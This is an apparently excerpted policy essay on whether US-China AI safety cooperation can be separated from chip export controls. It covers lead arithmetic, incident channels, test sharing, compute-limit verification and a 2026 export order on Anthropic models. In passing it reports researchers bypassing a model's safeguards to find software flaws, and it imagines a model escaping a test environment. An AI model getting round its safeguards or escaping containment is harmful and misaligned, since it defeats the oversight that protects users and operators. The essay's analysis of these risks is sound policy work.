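If the truce holds but China suspends the dialogue when the remote-access rule's licensing deadline passes in February, that would suggest chips matter more to the AI talks than tariffs do. A suspension after an American arms sale to Taiwan would reveal much less about trade, because Xi warned Trump about Taiwan in Shenzhen and Beijing has broken off talks over it before.

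An unexpected event could also test the incident channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries already had a telephone link. An AI channel would prove useful if one government used it during a trade dispute to report its own failure before the other discovered it.

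## Can AI safety be separated when AI is what the dispute is about?

So far, none of the AI understandings between Washington and Beijing has required either government to give anything up. An agreement limiting how powerful their models could be would require both to give up a great deal, and it would regulate the same technology that the chip controls are meant to keep from China.

### The argument against separation

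The case that the two matters cannot be kept apart runs roughly as follows:

1. A serious safety agreement limits which AI systems a country may build, or how fast it may build them.
2. The same limit affects the leading country and the one behind it differently, so it changes the size of the lead.
3. The United States controls chip exports in order to preserve that lead.
4. A limit on AI therefore changes what the chip controls achieve, and a change in the controls alters what each side gives up by accepting the limit.
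5. Neither government can therefore judge a safety agreement without also judging the trade restrictions.

The steps about the lead are hard to fault. The opening premise is weaker, because a lot of safety cooperation limits nothing. A telephone line for reporting accidents leaves every model exactly as capable as it was. So the argument applies to some agreements much more than to others, depending on how they are connected to the rivalry. Three connections matter:

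- **Capability.** A limit on AI can shrink, preserve or widen the gap between the two countries.
- **Information.** Safety methods and test results can reveal what a country's models can do, or help a rival to improve its own.
- **Equipment.** Checking that the other side is keeping an agreement may require the chips that one side refuses to sell.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give examples of how working together on AI safety could give a rival sensitive information or a chance to do harm. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it safer, but also more useful. Estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's computer networks takes detailed knowledge of those networks, which no government wants to give a rival. A partner could also hide a flaw in jointly built software. Nuclear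 weapon locks were easier to discuss in the 1960s because officials could explain them without revealing much about the weapons.

What one side reveals in AI safety talks can benefit the other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials supported the talks partly because they would show Washington China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives Washington a good reason to attend and Chinese experts an equally good reason to say little.

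### What a limit does to an eight-month lead

Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, Chris McGuire estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China was eight months behind the United States in AI. McGuire worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. He thought much tighter export controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months.

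Suppose he is right about the eight months, and that both countries normally advance at the same pace. Put today's American frontier at 0 and China at −8, and count progress in months. After a year, the positions would be as follows:

| Arrangement | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Common ceiling at today's frontier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal pause, both stop | 0 | −8 | 8 |
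| Equal pause, China secretly continues at half speed | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Equal pause, China secretly continues at full speed | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Equal pause, United States secretly continues at full speed | 12 | −8 | 20 |

A common ceiling restrains only the Americans for the first eight months, even though it sounds even-handed. China then reaches the ceiling and the American lead is gone. An equal pause preserves the lead, but only if both sides stop, and China has to accept second place for as long as the pause lasts. The United States therefore has an obvious reason to prefer the pause, and China the ceiling.

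Export controls now enter the talks even if nobody raises them as a grievance. If tighter controls halved China's pace, it would take 16 months to reach the ceiling instead of eight. A Chinese negotiator would want to know before signing whether Washington planned another chip rule, and an American negotiator would want to know whether Congress or the president might relax the existing ones. In a pause, both would care about what each side could buy during it, since a country that spent the year stockpiling chips would advance faster once the pause ended.

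The ceiling would also preserve the American advantage in computing power, because it would limit how good a model could be but not how many copies a country could run. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Even if their models were equally good, the United States could therefore run far more copies, although China also has chips it has imported, smuggled or rented. This means Washington would give up less by agreeing to a ceiling, but it makes a ceiling less attractive to Beijing and gives Beijing another reason to ask about chips.

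The single figure of eight months hides differences between areas, since a country can be close behind in writing software and much further behind in something else. But the problem does not depend on the exact number. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They favour a joint halt and acknowledge the loss of the American lead as one of its disadvantages.

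### Should chips be part of the bargain?

McGuire wants a safety-only dialogue alongside "maximum pressure" through export controls. He argues that Beijing worries much more about falling further behind than about terrorists misusing a model, and will not accept real limits while it thinks it can catch up. If the gap grew wide enough, Beijing might want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American models would detect any cheating.

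This theory of leverage is coherent, since linkage works when the other side wants the agreement more, but it would work slowly. A lead can grow by at most one month per month, and only if China stops completely. If China continued at half speed, an 18-month lead would take 20 months to build, and a 24-month lead would take 32. McGuire writes that models are doubling in capability every four months, so in 20 months capability would double five times, a 32-fold increase, before the pressure had its intended effect. A government with such a large lead would also have less reason to accept limits on itself.

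McGuire's separation of safety talks from chip controls is also incomplete. He would keep chips off the agenda but use chip controls to change what China accepts on safety, which is linkage without a stated demand. He believes the Cuban Missile Crisis made the first superpower agreements possible, but he rejects waiting for an AI equivalent to persuade China. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 weakens his claim about the crisis, because it began four years earlier.

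Anthropic, an American AI company, gives a different reason for tighter controls. According to the news site Domino Theory, Anthropic argued in a May 2026 memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their products out with less testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate. If so, a lead would give American companies more time for safety. It would give them less time if they mostly race each other, as Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks they do, because being ahead of Chinese companies does not ease competition at home.

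The industry analyst Paul Triolo argues that tighter controls will damage the safety talks. He objects that Anthropic does not explain in its memo how deeper cooperation on safety would survive harsher restrictions, and he expects Chinese experts to be less forthcoming if Washington describes their progress as theft. China has so far kept talking after each new chip rule, which is evidence against his view. But that evidence is limited, because Triolo is worried about technical exchanges that require experts to be candid, and those have barely started.

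Sebastian Mallaby, also at the Council on Foreign Relations, would offer looser controls in return for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that since they did not stop China from building powerful AI, Washington should be willing to compromise on them. His offer at least gives China a reason to accept terms it would otherwise reject, as in the packages that make both sides better off. But the less effective the controls are, the less China should concede to have them removed. Mallaby can answer that Chinese companies still call them a serious constraint, though that strengthens the case for keeping them. Chip sales are also hard to reverse. If China stopped observing the pact, which it could do in a day, Washington could not get the chips back.

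In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Scott Singer rejects any "chips for safety" deal. He argues that the two countries do not need such a trade to address the worst risks, because a model built in either country could help someone cause a catastrophe in the other. He also thinks China takes these risks more seriously than it did in 2024. The Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. Mallaby's supporters could reply that shared fear may be enough for the two countries to exchange methods, but perhaps not for China to accept a limit that leaves it permanently behind.

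In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) want regular meetings at which technical experts describe how they test models and reduce risks. Neither side would offer to do something in return for action by the other. Export controls, restrictions on freely downloadable models and Chinese access to American models would all be off the agenda. They call this approach "parallel", a term they borrow from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, who expects each government to act on safety out of self-interest and thinks that seeing the other's precautions would make it less likely to assume the worst.

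Their proposal avoids the capability connection because it requires no limits, but this is also its main weakness. Each side would adopt only the precautions it already thought worthwhile. If the danger comes from a race in which neither side dares to slow down alone, describing their tests to each other will not end the race, though it might build enough trust for a later negotiation.

### The suspicion that safety means containment

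Chinese state media have raised the opposite worry, that Washington will use safety talks to pursue the aims of its chip controls. Thorbecke cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. In July 2026 Xi said AI must always remain under human control, but in the same remarks opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel mentions a Chinese state media article accusing Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

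The suspicion is partly self-serving, since a government that wants fewer restrictions can call any of them containment. But Americans have supplied some evidence for it. McGuire's plan combines a safety dialogue with an effort to widen the lead. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that some of the safeguards on its newest model were meant to protect the American edge in chips, for instance by keeping adversaries from using the model to optimize their own. The company was using "safeguards" to cover protection against competition as well as misuse.

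MacCarthy and Schonander respond that nobody should use safety talks to limit Chinese capabilities. Washington could make a promise to that effect credible by not restricting China's downloadable models, since it does not restrict American ones. But these models pose a safety risk because users can remove the safeguards after downloading them. Although the risk is real, an American who raised it would sound to a Chinese official like someone lobbying for China's competitors.

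### Five measures compared

The three connections are much stronger for some proposals than for others:

| Measure | Capability | Information | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | None | Slight | None |
| Human control of nuclear use | Almost none | None without inspection | None without inspection |
| Exchange of tests for biological misuse | Slight | Moderate to strong | Slight |
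| Joint model testing | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Verified limits on computing | Strong | Strong | Strong |

An *incident channel* can be kept almost completely separate from the trade conflict. A government that warns its rival that a model has escaped from a test environment reveals that the model can escape, but it decides what to say and when. Bucknall and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as an incident and who must be told what. Such an agreement would not require either side to give up chips or capability.

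*Human control of nuclear use* can be kept apart from the trade conflict because neither government wants AI to make that decision. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that Biden and Xi had to negotiate the timing of their 2024 statement, but not the restraint itself, which each would have exercised anyway. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", the only military field in which both governments would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. If so, the statement is a poor model for agreements on harder issues.

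The risk of an *exchange of tests for biological misuse* depends on what the experts share. Suppose a test consists of 200 questions about growing a dangerous virus. The experts could describe how they recruit biologists to write questions, how they score answers and what score should delay a release, and give away very little. But the questions and correct answers could help somebody grow the virus, and an unreleased model's scores would reveal how good it was. Singer similarly would share ways of organizing the teams that try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

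Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible subjects for talks. Risks from biological, chemical and similar weapons ranked near the top when he combined feasibility with value. But the seven former officials, who had negotiated with China, gave better than even odds of progress to only two subjects, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The six experts who worked in unofficial safety dialogues were more hopeful about nearly everything. Kimmel recruited most of the panel through his own contacts, so the results are only a rough guide.

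*Joint model testing* would require one country to let the other examine a valuable model. Even allies find this difficult, and a Chinese institute would presumably have to wait much longer for access than an allied one. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute was the only non-American government body to receive Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, for safety testing in April 2026. By September it had lost that privilege, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The article says British officials worried about a wider "protectionist shift" among American companies, though Anthropic had not explained its decision.

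The two countries could instead test their own models by a shared method and exchange the results. Each would then need a way to confirm that the other had reported honestly. Bucknall and colleagues consider such verification methods one of the more suitable subjects for rivals to research together, because the methods can confirm claims both sides already know about without revealing anything new.

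### What it would take to verify a limit on computing

Scher and colleagues have drafted the most ambitious kind of agreement. It would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor training above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit, and both countries have already trained models above it. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

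A verifier would have to establish two things: that each country was using its declared chips as it claimed, and that it had no undeclared ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways of doing this, which fall into three groups:

- **Features inside the chips.** A chip could keep a secure record of its work for confidential analysis.
- **Devices outside the chips.** Network taps could intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure how much power they use. Analysts would then check whether the readings matched the declared work.
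- **People.** Governments could protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies.

The methods that rely on people could begin fairly soon, but their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined government could probably evade the technical methods until engineers have done much more work. McGuire says an agreement with China would be impossible to verify. That reasonably describes the equipment that existed when Baker and colleagues wrote, but it is too strong as a prediction, because they found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified.

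The equipment connection is strongest for features built into chips. Washington would have to trust records made by Chinese chips, and Beijing records made by American ones, even though each would suspect the other's manufacturers of hiding a way to cheat or spy in them. Owners might have to replace chips that lack the right features, and China could buy American replacements only if Washington licensed the sale. Taps and sensors are easier to add to existing machines, but the strongest taps need redesigned hardware. The analysts would also need small groups of computers that both governments could physically guard.

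Chip controls have probably made it harder to count chips. If a Chinese company has smuggled some in, an honest declaration would reveal the smuggling, and the US government might use that information to punish the supplier. Washington would have to promise not to, so even a purely technical inventory would require a concession on export enforcement.

But verification could also help loosen the controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could confirm how buyers used exported chips, they might replace bans on whole countries with rules against particular uses. American companies would sell more, and China would have an incentive to accept monitoring. This adds a safeguard to Mallaby's bargain. It would still be linkage, but the linked issues would be related in substance, as missile defences and offensive missiles were in SALT.

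### When the model is the restricted item

In June 2026 the United States used an export control to address a safety problem. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to approved partners who defended computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at once, so it shut both models down for everyone.

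The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, though it says government testers agreed its safeguards were very strong. If Anthropic's comparison is right, a Chinese model already offered everything the order denied China.

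The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of software was not one. The order cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, yet it applied to all foreigners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the department used such a sweeping measure because, without broader safety rules for AI, it may have had no other tool except private orders to single companies.

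The order obstructed safety work as well as misuse. The British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and the ban on foreign nationals made no exception for it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also cut off people who defended computer systems in partner countries. More than 100 security researchers objected that it was hampering their work, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

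On 26 June the department again allowed selected partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had improved its safeguards and promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and cooperate on future releases. DW reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Any foreign institute planning to test an American model would have to allow for the chance of suddenly losing access.

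Before the government stepped in, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to the original Mythos. The company refused on the spot, according to The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted "Mythos" AI Model*, which relays a *New York Times* report. By July, Anthropic's programme for helping organizations find and fix their own flaws had grown to 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese.

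The refusal is easy to justify, because a model that finds flaws in a Chinese bank's software will find them in an American bank's too, and nobody could have ensured that the think tank used it only for defence. But it left Chinese banks less protected against criminals who might soon have similar tools. The two countries could get some of the benefit by sharing fixes instead of models. When an American company finds a flaw in open-source software and the software's developers publish a fix, users in China can install it too.

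### Exemptions for safety work

American export rules already contain some exemptions that allow a little safety work. The closest one, for cybersecurity, lets companies send controlled technical details to private organizations in China when disclosing a software flaw or responding to a cyberattack, according to the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. The law firm Mayer Brown (2022) found no similar general exemption for government recipients in the countries concerned, only a narrow one for certain technology. Another firm, Linklaters, says that disclosing a flaw to a Chinese organization associated with the government requires a licence. An American company could therefore warn a Chinese bank about a flaw more easily than it could warn the ministry that might respond to messages on an incident channel.

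Another exemption covers technical standards. Before 2022, American companies held back from standards bodies because they did not know whether they needed a licence to discuss even low-level technology with blacklisted Chinese firms that took part. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) acknowledged this when it relaxed the rules. The bureau's current text, *Patents and standards-related activity*, exempts mostly low-level technology and some encryption, if the participants intend to publish the resulting standard.

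This exemption would suit an agreed way of reporting incidents or describing a test. *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a China Focus student essay, points to an international committee on AI standards in which American and Chinese engineers already work together. It argues that safety standards can succeed where tariffs failed, because only about two dozen organizations build the most advanced models and none can avoid a definition the way exporters avoid tariffs by rerouting goods. However, the exemption would not help with the questions in a biological test, because publishing them would defeat their purpose.

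The Biden administration's short-lived controls on model weights had one licence exception, which did not single out safety research. Where it did not apply, officials would presume against exports to organizations based outside a group of favoured countries, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The exemptions of June 2026 were letters to one company, and others could not rely on them.

None of these provisions is a general exemption for AI safety. Such an exemption could name the institutes allowed to take part, cover testing methods and incident reports, and exclude model weights, dangerous biological knowledge and prompts that defeat safeguards. The Commerce Department could write it without changing any chip control. It would have to cover government institutes, which the cybersecurity exemption mostly leaves out, and China would need to create a similar exemption under its own export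 rules. This would make the first four measures in the comparison easier to carry out, but a verified limit on computing would still need an agreement about chips.
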